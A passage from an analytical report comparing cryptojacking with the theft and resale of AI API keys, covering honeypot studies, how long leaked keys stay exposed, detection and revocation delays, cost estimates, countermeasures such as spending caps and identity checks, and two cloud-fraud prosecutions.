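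The first use of a planted key is not always a theft. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring service, traced almost all the early tests of its own planted keys to one company. But a harmless-looking check may be the first step in a later theft. In the case Wiz followed, the thief waited four days before using a key heavily. Planted keys are therefore a good way to measure how quickly a key is found, but a less reliable way to measure how quickly it is abused.

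Honeypots may also miss the more careful thieves. The group that Unit 42 studied kept a list of Amazon accounts that leaked keys too often and ignored those accounts, presumably because it suspected a trap. The researchers had to create new accounts automatically to stay off the list.

Thieves now test AI access as quickly as cryptojackers installed miners. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026), by the security researcher hrbrmstr, describes decoy servers that handed out 52 sets of bait Amazon credentials in six days. The script that collected them posed as AI companies' web crawlers and also looked for the settings files of AI coding tools. On two different days, a thief's machine tried a credential on Amazon's cheapest text model ten seconds after taking it. Like Google's 22 seconds, these ten seconds are counted from the theft, not from the exposure. Smith's *AI Token Jacking*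 cites a Unit 42 finding that criminals feed stolen AI keys into relays within minutes. This evidence strongly supports the first half of the fourth prediction, that thieves automate the abuse.

### Keys that stay public for months

Planted keys attract visitors quickly, but many keys exposed by accident keep working for months. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched the home pages of about 10 million websites, using a September 2025 archive that records everything a browser loads. The search found about two million strings that looked like keys to 14 services, and harmless test requests showed that 1,748 of them still worked. Of the working keys, 181 were for OpenAI, and these appeared on 256 websites. The search covered only some services and one page per site, so the true number is higher.

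Testing leaked keys matters because many do not work. Demir and colleagues found 1,037 strings that looked like OpenAI keys, and fewer than one in five worked. The security firm Cyble reports finding ChatGPT keys on about 3,000 live websites and in more than 5,000 GitHub projects. If a similar share of those keys did not work, the number of usable keys would be much smaller.

To find out how long the keys had been public, Demir and colleagues checked older copies of the same pages, going back five years. The average was 12 months and the longest 60. The typical leak is probably shorter than the average, because a single snapshot is more likely to catch a key that stays public for two years than one that stays public for a week. But the keys were still public when the researchers counted them, so the average leaves out any exposure after that. Large companies leak keys too. According to KrebsOnSecurity's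 *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025), a key to private models of the AI company xAI was public for two months.

Thieves find keys on GitHub within minutes, yet a key on a public website can work for a year, probably because few thieves search websites properly. Of the exposures in JavaScript files, 62% were in bundles that software assembles just before a site goes live, so a scan of the original code would miss them. About a third of the exposed keys were also encoded in a simple way, and the thieves in Unit 42's study never found a key that the researchers had encoded similarly. Or thieves may have found some of the keys and used them too lightly for the owners to notice. Demir and colleagues had no access to the owners' bills or the providers' logs, so they could not count the abused keys.

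### Exposed model servers

Thieves search for open model servers as well as keys. Cohen and Fogel, of Pillar Security, based their account of Operation Bizarre Bazaar on decoy servers. The 35,000 attack sessions mentioned earlier averaged 972 a day, which works out to about 36 days of recording.

By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign that looked for servers connecting AI models to companies' files and databases, rather than trying to steal model access. Cohen and Fogel think that campaign was preparing deeper break-ins. In Operation Bizarre Bazaar itself, bots searched the internet for exposed servers, other machines tested what they found, and a marketplace sold access to more than 30 model providers at 40–60% below the official price. The tests came two to eight hours after public scans on average, a slower response than that of thieves who watch GitHub.

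If the marketplace charges by use, it takes in 40–60% of the official price, so a victim with a paid account would lose about 1.7 to 2.5 times what the marketplace earns. That ratio is far lower than the 17 that Jet Night would have had with 1,000 subscribers paying a flat fee.

Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, found independent evidence of the searching in the logs of a decoy server, which had received many requests with the question in the paper's title. The question is a simple way to check whether a model answers, and Stevens thinks the senders wanted to use open models rather than break into them.

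### From first abuse to detection

The detection lag is the less well measured of the two intervals that determine the bill. Decoys can't show how long an ordinary owner takes to notice a theft, and victims who do notice one seldom publish the date of the first unauthorized use.

*When AI Gets Hijacked*, by the security firm Permiso, describes the case with the clearest timeline. On June 25, 2024, Permiso put an Amazon key on GitHub and turned on prompt logging. Within minutes, strangers tried to use the key to reach AI models. Amazon noticed the same day that the key was public and warned Permiso, which deliberately left it working. For almost six weeks, visitors from 12 networks kept trying the account. On August 5, one of them, who apparently ran a sexual role-play service, began sending thousands of requests. Amazon blocked the account's access to models about 35 hours after this surge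 and 42 days after the first abuse.

The provider took 42 days to stop the abuse when the owner did nothing. Amazon objected to the experiment, telling the news site KrebsOnSecurity (2024) that the researchers had ignored basic security practices and had chosen not to act on its warning. The objection is fair, but an owner who overlooked the warning email would have been no better protected. The gap between 42 days and 35 hours also suggests that only heavy use attracts attention, so a thief who keeps usage light may remain hidden for a long time.

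Public cases vary widely in how long the theft went unnoticed. The non-profit that lost about $600,000 was METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, reports that thieves stole its key in March and that nobody noticed for weeks. This may be because METR was not paying for the tokens and so had no bill to alert it. At the other extreme, the developer who posted *Urgent* on a Google forum described about 1.65 million requests in under two days in June 2026. They made up nearly all of a $4,897 charge on an account that normally cost about $3 a month.

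These cases can't show how long victims typically take to notice a theft. People tend to complain in public when the charges are shocking, so the cases leave out thefts that add a few dollars to a large company's bill. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, 52% of organizations found the first evidence of the intrusion themselves, so presumably about half learned of it from somebody else. But that figure covers every kind of intrusion and doesn't measure how long discovery took.

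The evidence therefore gives only moderate support to the second half of the fourth prediction, that owners often discover the theft through the bill. Several small developers seem to have noticed it that way, but Amazon detected the surge in Permiso's account, and METR had no bill.

### What eight hours cost

The same delay in noticing a theft can cost almost nothing or ruin a small company, depending on how fast the charges build up. Eight hours of mining on a single hijacked cloud machine might add little to the owner's bill, while eight hours of using a stolen key to a leading model could add far more.

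For the machine, Trend Micro's test provides a price. Its miner raised the cost of one small machine from about $20 to $130 a month, or by about 15 cents an hour. For the key, Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* gives the exact charge in the case of the Mexican developers, which comes to about $1,715 an hour over 48 hours. The losses are

8 × $0.15 = $1.20 for the machine, and

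8 × $1,715 = $13,720 for the key.

The lag is the same, but the key's owner loses more than 11,000 times as much. To keep the loss to $1.20, the owner would have to cancel the key within about two and a half seconds.

These two cases differ so much partly because one involved a single small machine and the other was an extreme theft. A thief with a broad cloud credential can start hundreds of machines, but some key thieves use very little. Two days of abuse cost Permiso $3,500, according to KrebsOnSecurity.

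| Theft | Charge per hour | Loss after eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Miner on one hijacked machine | $0.15 | $1.20 |
| Role-play service on Permiso's key | $73 | $583 |
| Miners on 500 newly rented machines, at $130 a month each | $89 | $712 |
| Mexican developers' Gemini key | $1,715 | $13,720 |

A large mining theft can therefore cost more than a modest theft of model access, but the higher rates of spending come from stolen model access. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, reports a case from the security firm CrowdStrike in which an attacker made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. If each cost about 4.7 cents, like the requests on Permiso's account, the total would be roughly $9,300. Many may have been shorter or unsuccessful, so the real charge could be far lower. In a case that Unit 42 investigated, according to Smith, the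 charges came to nearly $1 million before the victim stopped them. At the Mexican developers' rate, charges that large would have taken about 24 days to accumulate.

The consultancy KPMG argues that a stolen key with no spending cap can be worth more to criminals than a rack of hijacked servers. That may be true, but KPMG's main example, the Mexican case, shows only what the victim was charged.

An alert about high spending helps less than it seems to if it arrives late. Suppose the alert is set to go off when the charges reach *L* dollars, and the owner sees it and cancels the key *d* hours later. The loss is

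*L* + *b* × *d*.

With a hypothetical limit of $50 and a delay of eight hours, the owner of the mining machine loses about $51 and the owner of the Gemini key about $13,770. Nearly all of the key owner's loss builds up during the delay, whereas the machine owner loses only about $1 in that time. Owners of mined machines could wait until the next morning to read their alerts, but owners of model keys need a safeguard that acts automatically.

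### From detection to revocation

An owner who learns of a leaked key does not always cancel it. Demir and colleagues emailed the owners of the affected websites, reached 1,729 of them, and then checked every day whether the keys were still public and still worked. Within two weeks, the number of exposures fell by about half, from 1,405 to 706, but the number of working keys fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. The totals probably differ because some services blocked the researchers' checks. OpenAI keys disappeared from websites fastest, dropping by 71%.

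Taking a key off a website does not make the key safe, because old copies of the page remain and a thief may already have saved it. After 172 days, 660 keys, or 56% of the original number, still worked. Exposures had also risen again to 1,019, which Demir and colleagues attribute to owners who put keys back by accident. Of the 53 recipients who acknowledged the warning, 39 had not known about the exposure. Owners who see thousands of dollars in unexplained charges probably act faster than those who get an email from a stranger, but nobody has published comparable figures for owners who see such charges.

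Even organizations that specialize in security can be slow to disable exposed keys. VPNCentral's *CISA contractor-linked GitHub leak exposed AWS GovCloud credentials and internal secrets* describes files that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had left public on GitHub. Some of the cloud keys in those files reportedly kept working for about 48 hours after the files came down in May 2026.

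Amazon tries to shorten this interval by restricting keys that GitHub finds in public code. In Unit 42's 2023 test, Amazon restricted the keys within two minutes of the leak, and the thieves arrived about four minutes after that. In Codatus' 2026 test, the restrictions came 4.5 to 9 hours after exposure, long after the first visitors. The slower response may be related to private projects that become public, but Codatus does not explain it. Clutch Security found that thieves often used a key before Amazon's alert reached the owner.

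Restricting a key gives less protection than revoking it. In 2024, the restrictions on Permiso's key did not cover AI models, and Amazon added that coverage only after the experiment. This example does not show how much automatic restriction or revocation has reduced theft.

### From revocation to the next account

Researchers have hardly studied how long a thief takes to recover after a key is revoked, partly because an investigator who watches one victim's account loses sight of the thief when the account closes. Google Cloud's *Threat Horizons Executive Snapshot* (2021) has one of the few direct observations. Fraudsters had collected free cloud credits through trial projects and fake startups, and when Google stopped them, they "quickly switched" to another Google programme. The report doesn't give the time this took, and the fraudsters opened their own accounts instead of stealing other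 people's.

Unit 42's evidence is indirect. The mining group it followed had been active since at least December 2020, despite Amazon's restrictions on leaked keys. Between August 30 and October 6, 2023, 474 separate machines mined for the group's wallet. Unit 42 suspects that some victims had leaked their keys in places Amazon did not check. The group could evidently replace lost machines, but nobody knows how long any replacement took.

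A thief with a reserve of keys, such as the operator of the 36-key relay that Sysdig found in 2025, can replace a revoked key almost immediately. A thief working alone with a single key has to search for another, which the planted-key tests suggest could take anything from minutes to days. Revoking a key promptly protects its owner, but it interrupts a lone thief much more than a relay.

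## Before-and-after evidence on countermeasures

A thief can replace a revoked key, so only a before-and-after comparison can show whether a defence reduces theft overall. Cryptojacking allows this comparison for the closure of the browser-mining service Coinhive in March 2019 and for the limits that software companies put on free computing from 2020 to 2022. There is less evidence on stolen model access, and much of it comes from tests with planted keys.

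### The closure of Coinhive

Coinhive's closure works as a natural experiment because many websites depended on the service and it stopped on an announced date. On February 26, 2019, the company said mining would end after March 8.

Estimates of Coinhive's share of browser mining differ. *WebAssembly and Security* (2024), a review of research on a code format that browser miners used, cites a crawl by Rüth and colleagues in which 75% of mining sites used Coinhive. *Truth in Web Mining* (2018) puts the share at 69%. Bijmans, Booij and Doerr (2019), in *Inadvertently Making Cyber Criminals Rich*, crawled 48.9 million domains and found a share of only 49%, partly because their crawler also caught miners that the usual blocklists miss. A rival, CoinImp, had handled more connections than Coinhive since mid-April 2018.

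Most of the decline in browser mining came before the closure. Hong and colleagues had published a list of 2,770 websites that were mining in February 2018. Bijmans and colleagues checked the list again on February 12, 2019, two weeks before Coinhive announced its closure. They reached 2,435 of the sites and found only 340 (14%) still mining. *Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?* (Varlioglu, Gonen and colleagues, 2020) reports that 24 of the 2,770 sites were still mining about eight months after the closure. The paper's figure of a 99% decline therefore covers the period since early 2018. If the sites that Bijmans's team couldn't reach had also stopped, about 88% of the drop (2,430 of 2,746 sites) came before the closure.

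The list lost 86% of its miners in the year before the closure. At the same pace over the next nine months, the number left would have been

340 × 0.14^(9/12) ≈ 78.

Since the later check found 24, the closure may have stopped mining on about 54 sites that would otherwise have continued. This estimate is rough because the two teams may have detected miners differently and the pace could have changed without the closure. A fixed list also leaves out sites that start mining later. Varlioglu and colleagues found 632 other mining sites, so browser mining had not ended.

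Few sites switched to another service. Bijmans and colleagues followed the mining sites from their own crawls until May 5, 2019, and saw Coinhive's numbers collapse once mining stopped. CryptoLoot and CoinImp gained a little, but only when Coinhive's servers went offline and pages began to show errors. Bijmans and colleagues read this as confirmation that intruders rather than site owners had installed many of the miners. Those intruders had little reason to return, because with Monero at $50, the average site in Musch and colleagues' calculation would have earned about $1.30 a day.

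Many intruders left the dead Coinhive scripts in place. Malwarebytes' *Cryptojacking in the post-Coinhive era* (2019) reports that the firm was still blocking about 50,000 requests a day to Coinhive's addresses in spring 2019. According to ForkLog, those addresses still drew over 3 million requests a day in 2021. A count of sites that contain a Coinhive script therefore does not show how many were still mining.

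Three other changes happened around the same time:

- The price of Monero fell from $342 in March 2018 to under $50 in February 2019, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2019).
- Monero's developers changed the hash function from time to time, and miners had to update their software to keep earning. In its closing statement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Coinhive Monero Miner Set to Close*, Coinhive blamed the price and a drop of over 50% in its hash rate (guesses per second) after the last change. The next change was due on March 9, the day after Coinhive stopped, so crawls cannot separate the two effects.
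- Browser extensions, antivirus programs and company networks had begun to block miners. Avast's *Will Coinhive's end lead to the end of browser-based cryptomining and cryptojacking?* calls blocking by security companies possibly "one of many reasons" for the decline. Tekiner and colleagues add that automatic blocking also drove out honest websites that had hoped to replace advertising with mining.

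After an earlier change at Coinhive, most criminals reportedly switched services instead of giving up. When a hacked site's owner complained, Coinhive used to cancel the attacker's key, but the script kept mining and Coinhive kept all the coins instead of its usual 30%. It ended this practice after KrebsOnSecurity exposed it in March 2018. Troy Mursch, a researcher who had tracked the hacked sites, said that most of the criminals then moved to services with lower fees. CoinImp's rise a few weeks later fits that account, although Bijmans and colleagues don't make the connection. *A first look at browser-based Cryptojacking* (2018) similarly found that Coinhive's users seemed to move to lesser-known services when companies blocked it. The price of Monero apparently mattered, since thieves switched services while it was high and mostly gave up when it was low.

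Browser mining never regained its earlier prominence. *An Empirical Study of Real-World WebAssembly Binaries* (2021) found that mining, once the main use of WebAssembly, accounted for less than 1% of WebAssembly programs on the web. Some of that drop reflects growth in other uses. Coinhive's closure probably hastened a decline that had other causes.

### Free computing and its limits

Companies such as GitHub and GitLab offer continuous integration (CI), a service that builds and tests programmers' code on the company's machines whenever the code changes. They gave away some computing time on these machines, and miners disguised their programs as tests. Security researchers call the abuse of free accounts "freejacking".

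In *Robbery on DevOps* (2022), Li, Liu and colleagues searched GitHub projects and CI logs for wallet addresses and mining pools. They found 1,974 cases in 30 campaigns that together earned over $20,000 a month. The study describes CI services as a replacement for browser mining, which had faded because newer mining methods needed more resources than a browser could supply. But the earliest cases date from 2014, before Coinhive existed, so Coinhive's closure did not start CI mining. The Record's *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms*, from May 2021, describes gangs that had previously hijacked servers, not mined in browsers.

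Cryptocurrency prices explain the timing better. *Crypto miners are killing free CI*, a post by LayerCI, one of the affected companies, points out that the total value of cryptocurrencies rose from $190 billion in January 2020 to $2 trillion in April 2021. The Record lists ten providers that miners had abused by then, and several restricted their free service.

| Date | Provider | New limit |
|---|---|---|
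| February 2021 | Microsoft Azure | No more free CI grants for open-source projects |
| April 2021 | GitHub | A project member must approve jobs from first-time contributors |
| May 2021 | GitLab | New free users must provide a payment card |
| July 2021 | GitLab | New public projects get a quota of minutes |
| November 2022 | Heroku | No more free plans |

The approval rule from GitHub (2021) stopped strangers from running mining code through other people's projects. According to TechBeacon, Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, said this was not the miners' main method and called fighting them a "cat and mouse game".

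GitLab left the most useful record. GitLab (2021) expected its payment card check for free accounts to be "imperfect" but to reduce abuse. According to *Help Trust and Safety mitigate crypto-abuse*, an internal proposal that the company made public, the check had helped by September, but abuse was rising again because some miners were using one card for many accounts. The proposal gives no numbers. A plunge in Bitcoin's price shortly before the check began also complicates the comparison, because it alone would have discouraged miners. Wayne Haber, a GitLab engineering director, told The Daily Swig (*GitLab tackles crypto-mining abuse with payment card checks for free accounts*) that abuse varied with both the defences and the value of the coins.

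One card for many accounts matters because each account earns so little. TechRadar's *Free cloud dev accounts are being abused for crypto mining* reports Sysdig's estimates for a campaign called PurpleUrchin. Each free GitHub account cost GitHub $15 a month, and mining one Monero coin, worth about $150, would cost the platform about $100,000. That is a cost ratio of about 667, and each account would earn

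$150 × ($15 / $100,000) ≈ $0.02 a month.

The group was not yet mining Monero, so this figure is only an illustration. Still, if an account earns two cents a month, a check that costs the thief even a dollar per account makes the scheme unprofitable, unless the thief can reuse the same card across accounts.

PurpleUrchin also shows how thieves spread across platforms. Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* counted 100,723 of the group's accounts on Heroku, a service for running applications. In November 2022 the group was opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute. This surge looks like a move from Heroku, which had announced that it would end its free plans on November 28, partly because of the work of managing fraud. Unit 42 thinks the group probably chose GitHub because accounts were easy to open there. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining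 Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) had also exposed the group in October, which may have sped up the move.

### Why mining is easier to recognize

A miner repeats the same kind of calculation nonstop and reports to a mining pool, often one whose address security firms already know, so a cloud company can look for constant processor load or connections to pools. Detection is harder on CI services, where ordinary jobs also keep the processor busy. Li and colleagues' tool, Cijitter, avoids the need to identify miners with certainty by adding delays to jobs. The delays hurt mining far more than other work because a miner has to finish a series of tasks on time. In tests, Cijitter made mining unprofitable, while 94.3% of ordinary jobs took less than 10% longer.

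Google is confident enough in its detection of cryptomining to offer a guarantee. Its *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program* gives customers credits of up to $1 million in any 12 months if Google fails to detect mining on their rented machines and warn them. To qualify, customers must have one of the higher tiers of Google's security product and follow its recommended practices. Tim Peacock, the Google product manager who announced the programme, wrote that one attack could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in days. Customers must claim within 30 days of the start of an attack, so those who learn of it from a monthly bill may be too late. The guarantee covers only Compute Engine, Google's service for renting machines, and not calls to hosted models.

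A similar promise for stolen model access would be harder to keep. Requests made with stolen access don't involve a mining pool and look like any other customer's. A provider can watch for a new location, a model the customer hasn't used before or a sudden jump in volume, but a growing company may show all three. Delays would not help much either, because a relay's customer can still use a late answer, whereas a late mining result is worthless.

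### Counterparts for model access

**Key scanning.** Software searches public code for strings that match a provider's key format, and the provider then restricts or cancels the keys it finds. Amazon does this for keys on GitHub, but the tests with planted keys measured how quickly it responded, not how much theft it prevented. To measure that, researchers would have to plant similar keys with and without automatic restriction and compare the charges. Scanning GitHub also doesn't find keys on websites or keys that thieves take from a company's systems, as they did in October 2026.

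**Spending caps.** An alert tells the owner about the charges, while a cap stops them. A cap still lets through whatever the thief spends before the provider's meter catches up. With a cap of $50, a meter that runs ten minutes late (an invented delay) and the Mexican developers' rate of $1,715 an hour, the loss would be

$50 + $1,715 × 10/60 ≈ $336,

compared with about $13,770 for an alert that the owner acts on after eight hours. The drawback of a cap, and the reason many providers set no limit, is that it also cuts off the owner's own service. That may cost a busy company more than the theft would.

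Spending caps might also reduce the number of thefts if most owners used them. A reseller who charges a tenth of the official price can earn at most $5 from a key with a $50 cap, and has to pay whoever stole the key out of that.

A low starting quota on new accounts slows a thief's spending. In Brucato's calculation for Claude 2, cutting the quota by 90% would have cut the maximum daily bill from $46,080 to $4,608. Low quotas work best against thieves who open accounts themselves, though PurpleUrchin got around such limits by opening more accounts. They do little to protect an established customer, because a stolen key comes with whatever quota the customer has built up. A thief who has a credential with broad permissions can also request a higher quota, as an attacker did in April 2026.

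A short-lived credential, such as one that expires after an hour, is useless to a thief who finds it on a website months later. It would also have stopped the thief Wiz followed, who waited four days before using a stolen key heavily. It would not stop automated attacks that use a credential within seconds of stealing it, or an intruder who controls the system that issues new ones.

Keeping hosted models off until the customer asks for them has not stopped thieves with broad credentials, because those thieves turn the models on. This limit would work only if a separate administrator had the sole permission to lift it and the thief did not have that administrator's credentials. Blocking a single model helps less, because the thief can use the same key for another, as in Wiz's case.

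The case for most of these measures rests on how they work, not on counts of thefts before and after they were adopted. Caps and short-lived credentials have the best case because they limit the loss even if nobody notices the theft.

### Who pays the fraudulent bill

When attackers mined on free accounts, the provider paid for it. GitLab, GitHub and their rivals responded within months, and some ended their free offers. When attackers use a stolen key, the key's owner normally gets the bill, so the provider has less reason to act. Coinhive had the worst incentive, because it earned more from a hacked site after cancelling the attacker's Coinhive key than before.

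A model provider's gain or loss from a fraudulent bill *B* is roughly

(*p* − *c*) × *B*,

where *p* is the share of the bill it collects and *c* is its cost of computing the answers, as a share of the official price. Suppose a thief runs up $10,000 in charges and the answers cost the provider $4,000 to compute. A provider that collects $6,000 gains $2,000, while one that waives most of the bill and collects $2,000 loses $2,000. The formula leaves out customers who leave in anger, staff time spent on disputes, and computing power that could have served honest customers. These costs may well be larger than the gain.

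Providers have less incentive to stop abuse when the customer pays for it, but they still have some. Amazon restricts leaked keys even though the owner would get the bill. Free accounts are not a clean comparison either, because mining on them also slowed the service for paying customers, which gave the companies a second reason to act. Google's mining guarantee is a useful precedent because it makes the provider pay when it fails to detect the abuse. Extending it to model calls would give providers a direct reason to detect theft sooner, though they would have to rule out customers who report their own use as theft.

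### Does the activity move elsewhere?

The fifth prediction was that closing one channel moves some of the activity elsewhere while total theft falls somewhat. The mining record moderately supports the first half, that activity moves. Miners left Coinhive for cheaper services in 2018, and people abusing GitLab got around its card check. Some of the activity left mining altogether. Malwarebytes found that by May 2019 criminals were using hacked websites for fake software updates, malicious advertising and, on online shops, the theft of customers' payment details. Harm to the public can therefore increase even when mining falls.

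It is less clear whether these changes reduced illicit mining overall, because nobody counted it across all channels before and after any of them. The low earnings from browser mining and the small gains of Coinhive's rivals suggest that many thieves gave up. But Monero was cheap at the time, and the next price boom brought a wave of abuse of free accounts.

Thieves of model access can probably move more easily than cryptojackers. A relay with keys for several companies can switch its customers to a different model the same day. If companies tighten their defences one at a time, some of the theft would therefore probably move to their competitors. Caps across many providers would be harder to escape, because they reduce how much thieves can earn from each stolen key.

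## Court records and identity checks: what know-your-customer rules would catch

Spending caps and short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with someone else's account. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are meant to stop a thief from opening an account under a false name. How well they would work depends on what cloud companies ask of new customers and which answers they accept. Two prosecutions for illicit mining give unusually detailed evidence on both.

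### Ho Jun Jia: a stolen identity

In 2017 Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, forged US driving licences with Photoshop and offered them on a criminal forum. In return, The Star reports, the forum's owner gave him the names, addresses and card details of 70 people. One of them was Marc Merrill, a co-founder of Riot Games. Ho got the username and password of Merrill's American Express account, changed the email address on it to a similar one, and opened an account with Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in Merrill's name. He also set up a Gmail address to write as Merrill, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Crime Files*.

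AWS therefore had a real name, a working card and a customer who answered emails. Between November 2017 and January 2018, Ho bought about $5.2 million of computing on at least 40 occasions. He got about $250,000 more from Google. The US indictment, summarized in the Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*, alleges that he talked the providers into higher account privileges, more processing power and deferred billing. He was briefly one of AWS's largest users.

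AWS kept serving him after he left a $1.8 million bill unpaid. It suspended the account in January 2018, when "Merrill" stopped answering its emails about payment. Those emails had been going to the thief, so they could not have exposed him. Merrill's finance staff had paid some of the bills before anyone noticed the fraud. The providers later refunded the money and bore the loss.

Ho tried the same scheme with the details of another man, Harold Borland, and got $21 worth of computing. One likely reason for the difference is that AWS was more willing to extend credit to a wealthy executive.

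Ho mined about 1,470 Ether and sold 203 of them for around S$350,000. If he had sold the rest at the same price, he would have made about US$1.8 million in total, a cost ratio of roughly three. Police traced one of his user IDs to his social media accounts and arrested him in September 2019, about 20 months after AWS suspended the cloud account. In June 2022 a judge sentenced him to 10 years in prison on 12 charges, including drug consumption.

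### Charles Parks: companies of his own

Charles Parks, from Nebraska, took more than $3.5 million of computing and mined nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency without needing another person's identity. Between January and August 2021, he opened accounts under various names and company affiliations, some with email addresses at two companies he ran, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC. DCD's *Nebraska man indicted for defrauding two cloud providers in cryptojacking scheme* puts the losses at $2.5 million for a company in Seattle and over $969,000 for one in Redmond. The indictment's descriptions of the two providers fit Amazon and Microsoft.

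The providers asked Parks about suspicious usage and unpaid bills, and he put them off. According to the Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, he told one provider that he was building an online training company and wanted to serve 10,000 students at once. Neither the company nor the students existed. The Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Case* reports that the providers still raised his service levels and let him pay later. SecurityWeek's *Cryptojacker Arrested, Charged for Defrauding Cloud Providers of $3.5 Million* adds that the higher levels included graphics processors.

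Suspending an account barely slowed Parks, if the prosecutors' allegations are true. Reddick's *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking* reports that he allegedly had five accounts at one company and twice began using a new one within a day of losing the previous one for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity".

Police arrested Parks in April 2024, about 32 months after the fraud ended. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes. The $500,000 was about half the value of the cryptocurrency he had mined, though the court had not yet decided how much he must repay the providers.

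### What the KYC proposals ask for

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed identity checks for customers who rent computing power for advanced AI. At the time, they wrote, American cloud companies had no duty to verify customers before renting them advanced AI processors. A Chinese company that could not legally buy such processors could therefore use them over the internet.

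Egan and Heim wanted the checks to apply only above a threshold, set by the total number of operations a customer runs. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, which they can convert into operations without looking at what the customer is computing. Above the threshold, a provider would have to verify the customer, keep records, look for fraud and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Providers would need to cooperate, because a customer could otherwise stay below the threshold by splitting the work among several of them. Egan and Heim preferred this to a ban on cloud access, arguing that a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time, whereas an exported chip can't be called back.

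The scheme applies to training advanced models but not to inference, so it would not cover a relay's customers, no matter how many tokens they used.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a much broader rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Cloud companies had told the department that they normally required only an email address and a payment method. The rule would require every American company that rents out computing power to collect each customer's name, address, phone number, email address, source of payment and the IP addresses used to reach the account. The companies would also have to verify the identity of foreign customers and of any foreigners who controlled a customer or owned at least 25% of it.

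Providers could use documents or other methods, as long as they formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. They would keep the records for two years after the account was last used or closed. Foreign resellers would have to run the same checks, and a provider would have to end its relationship with a reseller within 30 days of learning that it was not doing so. Providers would also report foreign customers who trained large AI models that might help with cyberattacks.

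Ho and Parks might not have faced verification under this proposal. Parks is American, and the man Ho impersonated lived in California. A provider would have collected their details and, if it believed them, stopped there. Ho's internet address might have pointed to Singapore, but he could easily have disguised it.

The proposal also covers only services on which customers can run software they choose. Rented machines qualify. An API that only returns a model's answers probably does not, so most sellers of model access would not have to check their customers' identities.

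Providers could also apply for an exemption from the identity checks by showing that their security practices deter abuse. This exemption may be the part of the proposal most relevant to stolen access, because it rewards providers for monitoring how customers use their accounts.

### The rules in late 2026

The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized its 2024 proposal. The parts on foreign resellers and AI training depended on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks depended on Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which the Federal Register (2026) still listed in March among the measures against foreign cyberattacks, so the department could still issue that part. For now, cloud companies mostly decide for themselves how to check their customers.

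A newer rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, forces some of them to look into customers' ownership. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies are based, or have a parent company based, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres already serving such companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to five more countries. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes this as part of closer scrutiny of data centres abroad.

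The rule regulates chips, not accounts, but a data centre that wants to keep buying chips has to find out where its large customers are based. The rule does nothing to establish whether the person using a customer's account is authorised to use it. A group that Google suspects is linked to China ran models inside hijacked cloud accounts, and the records would list the owners of those accounts instead of the group.

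AI companies have added checks of their own. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required some API customers to show a government-issued ID before they can use its most advanced models, and each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days. Live face checks are stricter, but ChinaTalk reported that resellers were already helping buyers pass them.

Some models have been released only to approved customers. In June 2026 the US government let Anthropic release Claude Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026), which summarized a report by the news site Semafor. With so few customers, a company can know each one well. But a key stolen from an approved institution is worth more, because nobody outside the group can get the model legally.

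### Four kinds of thief

The value of an identity check depends on whether the thief has to pass it. The table sets out four cases.

| Case | Check at sign-up | Continuing checks |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen identity | Misses it if the name and card are real; a live face check might catch it | Heavy use by a new account, unpaid bills, a call to the real person |
| Shell company | Misses the first account; can catch later ones | Unpaid bills, use that does not fit the stated purpose |
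| Stolen key of a verified customer | Misses it | A sudden change in use, confirmed with the owner |
| Relay with many users behind one account | Catches relays that open accounts in bulk | Traffic that looks like many unrelated people |

**Stolen identity.** A name-and-card check would have passed Ho, who gave Merrill's real details. Ho might also have passed a check that asked for a photograph of a driving licence, since Ho forged such licences. A live face check would have been harder to beat, at least in 2017, before convincing fake video became easy to make. AWS had a better opportunity later, when an account only weeks old was spending at a rate that put it among AWS's largest users and owed $1.8 million. A phone call to Riot Games, at a number AWS had looked up itself, would probably have ended the fraud.

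A shell company that exists mainly to hold accounts can have genuine papers and a genuine owner. Identity checks on Parks's companies would have led to Parks, who had no known record of cloud fraud when he started. He lied about the purpose of the computing and his intention to pay, and identity documents can't verify either.

Verification would have helped with the second through fifth accounts, because a provider that records the person behind each company can refuse that person's next company. Parks could still have recruited somebody else to sign up, but that takes time and money and creates a witness. A refusal at one provider would not have stopped him at the other unless the two shared information.

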